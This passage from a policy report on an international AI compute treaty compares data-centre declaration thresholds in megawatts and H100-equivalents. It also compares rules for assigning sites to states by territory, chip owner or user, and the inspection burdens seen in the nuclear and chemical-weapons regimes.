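The choice of unit can change which sites must be declared, as two sites in the September records show. Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei, in Hebei province, has 169 MW of IT power but only about 31,900 H100e. The American cloud company CoreWeave owns a site in southern Norway with 42 MW and about 50,800 H100e. A treaty threshold of 100 MW would require China to declare Zhangbei and leave Norway with nothing to declare, whereas a threshold of 50,000 H100e would exempt Zhangbei and require Norway to declare the CoreWeave site.

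The difference comes from the chips. Globaia lists about 213,000 Nvidia H20s at Zhangbei and 20,000 Nvidia B200s in Norway. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market and made it slow enough to comply with American export rules. Each H20 counts as 0.15 H100e and each B200 as 2.5. Zhangbei therefore has less computing capacity than the Norwegian site, despite having more than ten times as many chips and four times the power.

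The choice of unit matters more for Norway than for China. China would have other sites to declare under either rule, at Horinger and Ulanqab, so the unit affects only how many sites it declares. Norway's only working site is the CoreWeave one, so the unit determines whether Norway has any duty. The United Kingdom is in much the same position, because its one site on the list, a Google data centre at Waltham Cross near London, has 124,000 H100e but only 88 MW.

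A power threshold generally constrains states with slow or old chips more, while a capacity threshold constrains states with the newest chips more. The next table shows, using one site for each type of chip, how much computing capacity fits into 100 MW and how much power 50,000 H100e needs. The Lordstown site, in Ohio, is still under construction.

| Chip | Example | H100e in 100 MW | MW for 50,000 H100e |
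|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | Alibaba Zhangbei | 19,000 | 265 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Huawei Horinger | 48,000 | 103 |
| Nvidia H100 | Meta-QTS Hillsboro, Oregon | 69,000 | 73 |
| Nvidia B200 | CoreWeave Norway | 121,000 | 41 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Stargate Lordstown | 255,000 | 20 |

A 100 MW data centre can hold 13 times as much computing power with Rubin chips as with H20s. A second Norwegian site, at Narvik in the far north, is due to have 30,000 Rubin chips at the end of 2026, with Microsoft as the likely user. It would have 265,000 H100e on 92 MW, more than twice Horinger's total in the September records. Norway could then host more than 300,000 H100e at two sites without having to declare either under a 100 MW rule.

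One big advantage of a power threshold is that outsiders can check power more easily than computing capacity. Even if Epoch AI's power estimates are off by its usual factor of 1.4, Zhangbei is above 100 MW and CoreWeave's Norwegian site is below it. The capacity estimates are less certain. If Zhangbei had Huawei's Ascend chips and got as much computing per megawatt as Horinger, it would have about 80,000 H100e, and a 50,000 H100e threshold would cover it after all. The parties would need an inspection, or at least trustworthy purchase records, to determine whether it does.

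A treaty could also use both units, requiring a declaration from any site that reached either 100 MW or 50,000 H100e. On the September records, this rule would cover 62 sites in six states. The capacity threshold alone would cover all of them except Zhangbei. Because the second test would add only one declaration, it seems an easy improvement, at least for a treaty with thresholds of this size.

Even a threshold in megawatts needs a precise definition. The Waltham Cross facility has 88 MW of IT power, but about 106 MW in total once cooling and other losses are included. A 100 MW threshold would therefore bind the United Kingdom if it covered the whole facility's power, but not if it covered only IT power. The definition would also need to specify capacity or actual consumption, since Epoch AI says that data centres typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and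 maintenance. For Colossus 2 this would mean an average IT load of about 750 to 1,000 MW, so a threshold of 1 GW in actual consumption might not apply to any site in the world today.

The treaty would also have to define a site. The counts above treat a whole campus as one site, and applying the threshold to each building would give quite different results. Ulanqab and Horinger averaged about 30,000 H100e per building in September, and Zhangbei about 5,000. A threshold of 50,000 H100e per building would therefore probably cover none of the known Chinese sites, so negotiators who wanted China in the treaty would have to count whole campuses. The per-building threshold would also miss the three-building site on the Indonesian island of Batam, where no building has more than about 44,000. It would still cover the single buildings at Waltham Cross and in southern Norway, and the large American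 buildings.

### Why the count changes over time

Sites are growing quickly, so a fixed threshold covers more of them every year. When Biden signed the executive order, the largest site with a dated estimate in the records that Globaia republishes was a Microsoft campus in Iowa, with about 41,000 H100e in mid-2023. The order's threshold was slightly higher, at about 50,500. The census leaves out many older data centres, so the threshold may have covered a few sites from the start. Less than three years later, 61 known sites exceeded it, almost all of those on the list.

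Capacity thresholds go out of date faster than power thresholds. At the sites known in September, total capacity is due to grow 4.6-fold by the end of 2028, from 14 million to 64 million H100e, while IT power grows 2.7-fold. The rest of the increase comes from better chips. Over this period, the number of host states rises from four to seven with a threshold of 100,000 H100e, and from three to five with a threshold of 100 MW.

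A single expansion would take some states from having no duty to being among the largest hosts. Portugal has one site, at Sines on the Atlantic coast, with about 32,000 H100e. A second building there, due in September 2027, would take it to 541,000. Malaysia's largest site, DayOne Nusajaya, had 282,000 H100e in September and was then projected to reach 584,000 in early October as four more buildings opened. If they opened on time, Malaysia has already joined the United States above the 500,000 line.

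China may not have a site above 500,000 H100e even in 2028. Its largest in the projections is Ulanqab, with 388,000 H100e on 700 MW. A threshold of 500,000 H100e would then bind the United States, Malaysia, Portugal and the UAE but leave out China, whose participation matters most to the United States. A threshold of 500 MW would instead bind the United States, China and the UAE. With chips as efficient as Horinger's, the Z.AI campus would also fall short of 500,000 H100e, though only just. Better Chinese chips would put China above that threshold, as would a large Chinese site that nobody has reported yet. On current evidence, a high threshold measured in H100e is a poor choice for any treaty that needs both the United States and China.

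The UAE's place in the 1 GW row is also uncertain. The projection puts its campus at exactly 1,000 MW in January 2028, so a threshold of "more than 1 GW" rather than "1 GW or more" would exclude it. The projection also predates the Iranian attacks.

More efficient training, by contrast, is a reason to lower the threshold. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms and data make models more capable for the same amount of computation. A fixed limit on training therefore allows increasingly powerful models, and the parties may want to reduce it. They would then have to reduce the declaration threshold by a similar factor. Suppose a treaty started with a threshold of 10,000 H100e, and researchers then found a way to reach the same dangerous capability with a tenth of the computation. The threshold would have to fall to 1,000 H100e to give the same protection.

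In the MIRI proposal, the parties could change the training limits after the agreement took effect. A state could therefore join with nothing to declare and later acquire duties without buying more chips. A government that expects to stay below the limits would want to know who can change them, especially as only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council at first.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the central problem for enforcement is that as the computation needed for a violation falls, more actors can commit one, and monitoring them all costs more. They call the level at which a given measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point". The search for undeclared facilities fails first. Measures inside declared facilities hold up fairly well, because inspectors and devices monitor each chip wherever it is. Tracking new chips from the factory also continues to work.

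Splitting a training run between sites has much the same effect as more efficient training. Microsoft already links its Fairwater campuses in Georgia and Wisconsin, which the census lists as two separate sites. This doesn't change the count for now, since each had more than 400,000 H100e in September. But if developers could link sites of 10,000 H100e in the same way, a threshold of 50,000 per site would no longer cover all the computing that mattered.

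The parties could respond by lowering the threshold or by counting linked sites together, as the MIRI draft does for chips that work jointly on a task. Counting linked sites together keeps small, unconnected data centres out of the treaty. However, it makes the duty to declare depend on how operators use their chips, which is much harder to observe than where the chips are. It could also bind a state that hosts only a small part of a network spread over several countries.

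### What a lower threshold costs

A treaty with a threshold of 1 GW, the top of the range, would be easy to check because campuses that large are easy to see by satellite. It would bind almost no states, since only the United States is known to have one in operation today. The United States would be making a commitment to the rest of the world and getting in return only the prospect that other states would have to declare their facilities if they built on the same scale.

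A threshold near the bottom of the range would bind many states. No public list counts every cluster above 16 H100e, but dozens of states probably host one, since universities, hospitals, banks and quite small companies can afford the $500,000 price. At the same price per chip, the 505 H100e of Aguirre's lower level would cost about $16 million, which many governments and firms could also afford. Each of these states would need a national authority to collect reports from owners, and the treaty's inspectors would have far more places to visit.

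A lower threshold also makes checking harder. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite searches are reliable only above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100e. Below that, the parties would have to rely more on sales records, chip tracking and their own intelligence services. Records can help a good deal. At the time of Koopmanschap and Barten's study, Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to a particular company, though it had located the facilities for only 15% of the total. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole, and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. A low threshold would have to bring in those 3.4 million chips, and it is unclear which states they are in.

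A threshold of about 100,000 H100e or 100 MW would bind the United States and China, add only one or two other states for now, and stay well above the size at which satellite searches become unreliable. That is probably the right range for a treaty meant to let the two main powers see each other's largest sites. It wouldn't be enough to enforce a ban like MIRI's, because an undeclared site just below 100,000 H100e could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three hours. A ban at 10²⁴ operations needs a threshold thousands of times lower, which would add dozens of parties and weaken the checks.

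## Which state is bound when host, owner and user differ

A threshold determines which sites must be declared, and an attribution rule determines which government must declare them. A treaty could attribute sites by territory, making the host state answerable for everything on its soil, or by the nationality of either the company that owns the chips or the developer that uses them. All three rules point to the United States for most large American sites, but they often point to different governments for sites elsewhere.

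International law could support each of these rules. As Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, the territorial principle lets a state regulate what happens within its borders, and the nationality principle lets it regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. Several governments can therefore claim jurisdiction over the same data centre. The MIRI draft gives each party duties for clusters within its "jurisdiction", which could cover either principle, so negotiators would have to define the term.

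The choice also affects what information and access the bound state can provide. A host state can let inspectors into the building, but it may not know whose jobs are running there. The owner's government can order the company to report its chips worldwide, but it can't send inspectors into another country without permission. The developer's government has the easiest access to the people who know what the chips are used for, but it may have no power over the building or the hardware. The host state seems best placed to declare a facility's location, operator and capacity.

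### Five sites under each rule

Stargate UAE, which was still under construction according to the latest public evidence, is the easiest case. The UAE would have to declare it under a territory rule, and probably under an owner rule too, since Epoch AI lists G42, a state-backed Emirati company, as the likely owner of the chips. But reported export agreements would let G42, the American company Oracle, or both buy the chips, and if Oracle bought them, an owner rule would bind the United States instead. A user rule would bind the United States whoever owned the chips, because the user, OpenAI, is American.

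Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, owned by the Malaysian group YTL. Malaysia would be answerable for this site under a territory rule, and China under a user rule.

The owner rule is harder to apply here. If Speedmatrix owns the chips it ran, which state is bound depends on how the treaty defines a company's nationality. Speedmatrix is a Malaysian company, but its parent is Megaspeed of Singapore, the cloud company with the missing GPUs. US export guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), requires a licence for advanced chips if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is. A treaty that also went by the ultimate parent's headquarters would assign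 the Speedmatrix chips to Singapore.

The largest known site in Johor can't be attributed to a state by chip owner or by user, because Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* gives the owner as unknown and names no user. DayOne has its headquarters in Singapore, according to TechNode Global, and Data Center Map's *DayOne Gerbang Nusajaya* describes it as a 2025 spin-off from GDS, a Chinese data centre company. Neither fact shows who owns the chips, because companies like DayOne often rent space and power to customers who bring their own hardware. The site has an estimated 584,000 H100e, about half as much as China had made or legally imported by the end of 2025.

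Bulk Infrastructure, a Nordic company, owns the building at CoreWeave's site in southern Norway. Dataconomy's *CoreWeave and Bulk Infrastructure partner for major NVIDIA AI deployment in Norway* (2025) reports the deal under which CoreWeave installs its cluster there. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* assumes that CoreWeave leases the whole 42 MW building, because the building appeared to start up in July 2025, when Bulk expected the cluster to be ready. It lists OpenAI as the user, but only speculatively. A treaty would bind Norway if it assigned responsibility by territory, and the United States if it did so by the cluster's owner or, probably, by its user.

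Norway's second site, at Narvik, could involve three governments. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* lists Nscale, a British company, as the likely owner of the chips and Microsoft as their likely user.

| Site | Territory rule | Owner rule | User rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | UAE | UAE (probably G42) | US (OpenAI) |
| YTL data centre, Johor | Malaysia | Malaysia or Singapore (probably Speedmatrix or Megaspeed) | China (reportedly Alibaba) |
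| DayOne Nusajaya, Johor | Malaysia | unknown | unknown |
| CoreWeave Norway | Norway | US (CoreWeave) | US (possibly OpenAI) |
| Narvik, Norway | Norway | UK (probably Nscale) | US (probably Microsoft) |

An owner rule would produce some odd results. The United States would have to declare the United Kingdom's only site in the September records, Google's data centre near London. Once the Narvik site opens, the United Kingdom would have to declare it, although it is in the Norwegian Arctic. Norway would not have to declare either of the two large sites on its territory.

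### How the national totals shift

Public data give a fairly good total for each country under a territory rule, a partial one under an owner rule, and not much under a user rule.

| Rule | United States | China | Everyone else, or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory (capacity added since 2022) | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Owner (end of 2025) | at least 71% | just over 5% | up to 24% |
| User (end of 2025) | at least 28% | unknown | unknown |

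The 71% is the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that their share was 63% in early 2024. The 71% excludes other American owners. Adding SpaceX, which has absorbed the developer xAI, would raise it to nearly 74%, and adding CoreWeave would raise it further.

American companies own 71% of capacity and 72% is in the United States, but these figures don't show that American companies keep nearly all their chips at home. The 72% includes chips that belong to other companies, so some of the 71% must be abroad unless those other holdings are tiny. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not estimate where each owner's chips are, but it says that American cloud companies fairly often build in other countries. About 18% of capacity is outside both the United States and China, which is a rough ceiling on what American companies could own abroad if they have little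 in China.

Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, in 123 countries, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment value, a proxy for computing capacity. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of the value was 56%. Chinese-operated projects accounted for 5% of the total value, though the dataset probably misses many projects in China.

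Combining the 48% with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, they calculate that American jurisdiction could reach 76% of it:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

The 54% comes from a count of large cloud data centres in general, so 72% is a better starting point for AI chips. Applying the 48% and 56% shares only to the 18% outside both the United States and China gives a total American reach of 81% or 82%.

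This estimate is rough, because investment value is an imperfect guide to computing capacity and an operator doesn't always own the chips. Richardson and colleagues found no operator for 36% of the investment value, so the true share is higher if American companies run some of those projects. Still, a treaty that covered both facilities on American soil and American-owned chips abroad would probably extend the United States' obligations to something like another tenth of world capacity.

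User totals are much less complete. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Its central estimates for the end of 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100e, about 28% of the world's roughly 22 million. OpenAI and Anthropic used 2.9 million of that but owned very little of it. The remaining 72% of world capacity includes cloud computing for thousands of customers and systems that choose advertisements, and nobody has published a breakdown by user nationality.

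Even for the five developers, a user rule would have to define whose headquarters counts. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is in California. A rule based only on the developer's own headquarters would make the United Kingdom answerable for about 1.6 million H100e, nearly 13 times the capacity of its one known site. A rule based on the ultimate parent would assign all of that capacity to the United States.

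China's total would rise under a user rule, but by an unknown amount. Chinese companies have reportedly leased computing power in South-East Asia because they can't import the best chips directly. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, quotes an unnamed former manager of a Malaysian data centre project who says operators in the region may have reserved half of their contracted electricity for Chinese clients. That is one person's account of future demand, so it can't be used to work out what share of working chips Chinese clients use.

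The GPUs that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites amount to roughly 190,000 H100e if they are similar to the missing ones. If Chinese developers used all of them, which nobody has shown, they would add about 16% to the capacity that China had made or legally imported.

### Which countries have AI cloud regions, and who owns them

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Oxford researchers Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) used cloud regions to study the gap between where data centres are and who owns them. A cloud region is a group of linked data centres in one area, from which customers can rent computing power. The researchers recorded every region that six large providers offered in October 2023 and checked which kinds of Nvidia GPU were available in each. They also interviewed ten experts from policy, research and the cloud companies.

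The study found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately from mainland China. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries had GPUs. China had 27 and the United States 22, together nearly as many as the rest of the world combined. But most of the Chinese regions offered only older chips. The newest chip, the H100, was available only in eight American regions and one Dutch region.

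The study divides the world into three groups. The United States, China and 15 other countries form the "Compute North", which has chips suitable for training. Thirteen countries form the "Compute South", which has only older GPUs, better suited to running finished models. All other countries are in the "Compute Desert", where none of the six providers hosts GPUs. Lehdonvirta and his co-authors conclude that Compute North states could set conditions on the training of AI systems, while Compute South states would mostly be limited to controlling which systems run locally.

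The main weakness of the census is that it counts regions, and a region may have a hundred GPUs or many thousands. It also omits Google's own chips and all private clusters. The census placed Norway and the UAE in the Compute Desert and Malaysia in the Compute South, yet all three now have large AI sites or are building them. Some of that is new construction, but the method would have missed CoreWeave's and DayOne's sites anyway because neither company was among the six providers it covered.

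The 2024 study covered three American cloud providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). If each owns the chips it rents out, an owner rule would make two governments responsible for cloud regions in 30 countries. The number of governments is partly a result of the sample, although the researchers say these six companies make up the great majority of the public cloud market. They left the providers' nationality out of their analysis and recommended it for later work.

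The group's later paper on compute sovereignty, which a Chinese website lists as *人工智能计算主权*, examines how much AI computing a country has on its territory and the nationalities of the data centres' owners and the chip vendors. It covers nine providers with about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the paper counted 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, in 33 countries. Of those countries, 24 could train AI. European providers such as OVHcloud matter within Europe but not globally.

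The rise from 30 to 33 countries may be due as much to the three extra providers as to new construction. In both studies, most countries host no AI cloud region, so under a territory rule they would have no public cloud facilities to declare.

Assigning responsibility to the chip vendor's state would concentrate it even more. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed GPUs in every AI project whose GPUs they could identify. None of the treaty proposals discussed here holds the vendor's state responsible, but American export controls work roughly this way.

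### Hosts that already answer to Washington

Many host states buy their chips under American conditions. BIS tightened these in November 2026 with a rule that took effect on the 19th (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The rule also restores licence requirements for several groups of countries, one of which includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

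Buyers with an American parent company are exempt in the five named countries, but the exporter must report the transaction. Over time, these reports should give the US government a list of new American-owned chips in Malaysia and the other four countries, which it would need to make declarations under an owner rule.

The same rule has a test based on the user. Anywhere in the world, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. DayOne Nusajaya would reach it by renting about 0.13%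 of its capacity to Chinese customers.

The count includes linked data centres and applies to later changes of use. A data centre already above the threshold has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), the new restrictions will hurt Chinese companies that train models in countries like Malaysia and Thailand.

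Malaysia's government has gone along with this. Two days after BIS released the rule, the government said that Malaysian data centres must comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). When BIS blacklisted Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five related companies a few days later, Malaysia's investment authority prepared to advise all data centre operators not to host or serve them.

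*Courting the “compute neutrals”* (Seer and Tseng, 2025) reports that Malaysia also introduced its own permit rule for advanced American chips in July 2025, covering exports, transshipment and transit. The rule helps the government track chips leaving the country but doesn't record who uses those that stay. No export permit could catch another case the paper cites, in which Chinese engineers carried about 4.8 petabytes of training data into Malaysia on storage drives, rented Nvidia servers there, and went home after training their models.

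The US sets conditions for the Gulf states through individual deals. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department promised a joint working group to ensure that Stargate UAE met "robust U.S. security standards", according to a Reuters report in Gulf Today. Reported agreements would let G42 or Oracle acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. In November 2025 the department authorised sales of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements. If the 35,000 are single GPUs, they are about a third of what Stargate UAE's first phase needs.

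American export licences are confidential, so outsiders can't see their exact conditions, but a separate BIS programme for foreign data centres gives some idea of them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export license exception expanded* explains that a data centre can qualify in advance by meeting physical and cybersecurity requirements, after which American suppliers don't need a separate licence for each shipment. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register required even buyers in China to screen their customers and block unauthorised remote access if they bought certain chips under licence.

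Unlike a treaty declaration, these arrangements bind companies more than governments. The information goes to Washington, while a treaty would share it with China and the other parties. BIS can change its terms without asking the host state. The arrangements show that data centres in Malaysia and the Gulf can meet reporting requirements, but not that the host governments would accept the same duty towards Beijing.

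### Gaps and double counting

A territory rule has the least double counting, because each chip is in only one place, but it doesn't cover facilities in states that don't join. If only the United States and China joined, the rule would cover about 82% of AI capacity and miss Johor, Norway and the Gulf. A host government may also not know what it hosts. Norway has partly addressed this. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that it requires data centre operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

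Under an owner rule, the United States would have to declare CoreWeave's chips in Norway even if Norway stayed out of the treaty. The rule would miss chips whose owners are unknown or based in states outside the treaty, and a company could avoid it by moving its headquarters. Joint ownership could lead two states to declare the same chips, or each to leave them to the other. This could happen between Malaysia and China if the chips in a large Malaysian data centre, which Seer and Tseng say YTL and China's GDS developed together, belonged to the companies' venture. Outside investors also own parts of some of xAI's data centres in the United States.

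Both problems are worse under a user rule. Idle chips have no user, so a site could disappear from the declarations between two rental contracts. Other chips have a chain of users. Microsoft, for example, rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers, and a loosely written rule might count every company in the chain. A large site may also have many tenants, none of them above the threshold. China would have to declare arrangements like Alibaba's in Johor, but it would probably leave them out because declaring them could give the United States the evidence to blacklist another supplier.

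A treaty could make a state answerable for a facility under any of the three rules. With only the United States and China as parties, combining territory and ownership would raise coverage from 82% to perhaps 91%, if American companies own about half of the capacity elsewhere. It would also increase duplication. If Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States all joined and each declared Narvik, its projected 265,000 H100e would appear in the combined registers as 795,000. The parties could remove the duplicates by matching the chips' serial numbers, which the MIRI draft requires where they are available.

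## What declarations and inspections cost the states that host clusters

Under a facility-based treaty, the main burden for a state that hosts large clusters is that rivals could use the information it discloses against it, in peacetime or in war. Paperwork and inspections are a smaller burden. With no AI treaty in force, the best evidence comes from systems that already require declarations: the European Union's reporting scheme for data centres, nuclear inspections and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

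The burdens grow in different ways, so the same treaty could weigh much more heavily on one host than on another. The entries below are inferences from those systems and from what is known about AI sites.

| Cost | With more sites | With larger sites | What else matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling and updating reports | grows | hardly grows | how often chips move |
| Hosting inspectors | grows | grows, but more slowly | how sensitive the site is |
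| Exposing information | grows | grows slowly, since large sites are easier to see | what outsiders already know |
| Providing a target list | hardly grows | grows | whether the state has enemies within range |
| Setting a baseline for later limits | hardly grows | grows | whether the state is about to expand |

### Compiling and updating reports

Any party with something to declare needs an office that collects reports from owners, checks them and passes them on. The cost of this office is largely fixed. China implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers industrial plants as well as weapons, through a joint meeting of 17 government bodies and further arrangements in the provinces, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The United Kingdom's authority for the convention is part of its energy department, DESNZ. A state with one cluster could presumably manage with a small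 office.

Beyond that, the work depends on the number of sites and on how often hardware moves. A larger site has a longer list of chips, but its operator needs that list anyway. Nuclear reporting shows how much movement can matter. States report changes in their stocks of civilian nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that they aren't diverting it to weapons. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) counts 85,550 such reports from Romania, which had nine facilities, and 16,083 from Japan, which had 125. Under the MIRI draft, which requires notice of every chip movement, a host that was replacing its hardware would have much more to report than one that wasn't.

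The EU scheme shows how incomplete the data can be when thousands of operators have to report. It covers data centres with more than 500 kW of installed IT power and asks mainly about energy and water. In the first round, for 2024, 770 sites reported, or 35% of the estimated total, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). Six member states had no reports, and five had fewer than three. Austria had reports from 11 of an estimated 47 data centres, Bulgaria from 3 of 30, and Czechia from none of 50.

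Even the compliance rate is uncertain, because nobody has a reliable list of the sites that should report. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, found 80 Dutch sites in the scheme three months after the deadline. The Dutch trade association counted 128 data centres in the country and a commercial database counted 296, so compliance was 63% by the first count and 27% by the second, or higher if some of the missing sites were too small to have to report.

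Some of the reports that did arrive look wrong. The average site reported 17,075 kW of installed IT power and the median site 1,287 kW. At full load for a year, 17,075 kW would use about 150 GWh, but average reported IT consumption was only 15.5 GWh, or about 10% of that. The same calculation with the medians gives a much more plausible 48%. A few operators probably entered their power in the wrong unit, a mistake the study's consultants also suspect elsewhere in the data. Declarations in H100e under an AI treaty would be prone to similar mistakes.

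Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* reports that many operators didn't have the data. The company that runs the building often doesn't own the servers, and its tenants may not want to say what they have. The Uptime Institute has proposed that whoever operates the IT equipment should report it directly, under an anonymous identifier. A treaty would need a similar rule for sites like DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, where even the owner of the chips is unknown.

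These reporting failures matter more for a treaty with a low threshold than for one with a high threshold. By the rule of thumb of 1 MW per 1,000 H100s, a 500 kW data centre could hold about 500 of them, but most EU data centres have few AI chips or none. The owners of a hundred giant campuses could surely file declarations. A threshold of 16 H100e, as in the MIRI draft, would cover thousands of small operators like those that failed to report in Europe.

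### Hosting inspectors

An inspection takes up the time of the host state's officials and the operator's staff. In India, the national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention (NACWC) sends escort officers ahead to prepare the plant. Plant staff then give the inspectors a briefing and tour of up to three hours. The burden grows with the number of sites inspected.

Whether it also grows with their size depends on what the inspectors want to catch. Suppose they look for a random sample of the declared chips and want a 95% chance of noticing that some are gone. If a share *f* of the chips is missing, the sample has to be about:

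n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f)

Inspectors must check 299 chips to notice that 1% are missing, whether the site has 10,000 chips or a million. To notice that 1,000 are missing, they must check 29 chips at the smaller site and almost 3,000 at the larger one. A thousand missing chips are equally useful to a cheat whichever site they came from, so it makes more sense to look for a fixed number, which would mean more work at large sites.

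Nuclear inspections are the longest-running example, and inspectors spend far more time in some states than in others. The table shows figures for 2018, with effort in person-days (one inspector at a site for one day). For the last five states, the facilities column gives the number selected for inspection out of the number eligible.

| State | Facilities | Person-days of inspection | Estimated cost to the IAEA's regular budget (€ million) |
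|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 125 | 1,375 | 18.6 |
| Iran | 21 | 989 | 17.0 |
| Canada | 34 | 837 | 12.4 |
| Germany | 67 | 346 | 6.8 |
| United Kingdom | 3 of 61 | 188 | 2.1 |
| France | 3 of 17 | 123 | 1.5 |
| China | 3 of 25 | 61 | 0.9 |
| United States | 1 of 292 | 19 | 0 |
| Russia | 1 of 22 | 6 | 0 |

Japan, Canada and Germany, none of which has nuclear weapons, accounted for 38% of the world's 6,725 person-days of inspection. The five states in the table that have nuclear weapons accounted for 6%. The table shows zeros for the United States and Russia because voluntary contributions covered the inspections there.

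The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their civilian nuclear material. The five weapon states accept them only voluntarily, at facilities selected from a list. There is little point in checking that a state with nuclear weapons isn't diverting material to make them. In 2024 the IAEA still inspected just ten selected facilities in the five states, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency.

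The exemption spares the United States many inspections. If the IAEA had inspected all 292 eligible American facilities at Japan's average of 11 person-days each, the work would have taken about 3,200 person-days, nearly half of the agency's worldwide total. The weapon states still filed 55% of all reports on stock changes in 2018, so a state can declare a great deal and receive hardly any inspectors.

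Among the other states, effort mostly follows the size of the nuclear industry. *Analysis of the IAEA's Approach to Allocation of Safeguards Resources* (Robertson, 2016) found an almost linear relationship between the two in data for 2013 and 2014. This was surprising because the number of ways a state could get material for a bomb doesn't rise in proportion to the size of its industry. Effort also depends on the type of facility. In the largest group of states, which excludes Iran, an enrichment plant took 67 person-days on average and a power reactor only five. Iran, where the IAEA had enrichment plants to inspect and a special agreement to verify, took 47 person-days per facility, nine times as many as Germany.

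If each AI site took Japan's average of 11 person-days of inspection a year, the 60 known American sites above 10,000 H100 equivalents would need 660 person-days, the three Chinese ones 33, and Norway's single site 11. Having an inspector on site every day, which the MIRI draft allows for, would raise that to 365 per site. Even then, inspections would cost little compared with building the sites. The IAEA's whole regular budget for nuclear verification in 2018 was €139 million, while Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an AI data centre at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

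Nuclear negotiators could leave the weapon states mostly uninspected because the aim was to stop other countries from getting the bomb. That arrangement won't work for AI, because a treaty would have to restrain the countries that are already ahead. The United States and China host about 82% of the world's AI capacity, so if both accepted only voluntary inspections, compulsory ones would cover the remaining 18%.

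### How chemical inspectors choose a plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer model, since states with big chemical industries have the same duties as other members. States declare their relevant facilities, including plants that make more than 200 tonnes of ordinary organic chemicals a year, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects a sample. The number of plants India declares has risen to 602, according to NACWC, its national authority for the convention. China received 39 inspections in 2016, of which 28 were at industrial facilities and 11 concerned chemical weapons that Japan had abandoned there.

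In 2015 the OPCW had 4,278 ordinary chemical sites to choose from but the budget for only 169 inspections, enough to visit each site once every 25 years. States have therefore argued about how it should choose which sites to inspect.

When these inspections began in 2000, every state had an equal chance, as Gulay and Forman (2015), in *Data Analytics and the CWC*, explain. The OPCW picked a state and then a plant within it, so the only plant in a small country was far more likely to receive a visit than any one plant in a large producer. Since 2008 the draw has taken account of how many plants a state has and how relevant they are. The score for relevance, in the version Gulay and Forman describe, is:

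A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

N is the number of production units at the site, M the production range, G the main activity, P whether the site makes certain higher-risk chemicals, and A whether inspectors have been there before. The exponent of 1.5 means a site with four times as many units scores eight times as high.

This moved inspections towards the big producers, but OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2022) records complaints from some states about repeat visits to the same plants. Three quarters of the 79 states with inspectable sites had almost no uninspected plants left, while four or five would still have many for years. Another guideline asks for inspections in at least half of these states each year, and preferably 60%. The 2021 plan covered 56% of them, though the pandemic stopped most of the visits. In that plan, Asia had 59% of the sites and 47% of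 the inspections, while Eastern Europe had 4% of the sites and 9% of the inspections. Yearly limits on inspections per country explain part of the gap.

The method of choosing sites to inspect would matter even more for AI, because the United States has 60 of the 69 known sites above 10,000 H100e. With ten inspections a year, if each of the eight host states had an equal chance of being picked, inspectors would visit a given American site once every 48 years on average and Norway's only site more than once a year. If each site had an equal chance, the United States would get almost nine of the ten inspections, and Norway would get one about every seven years.

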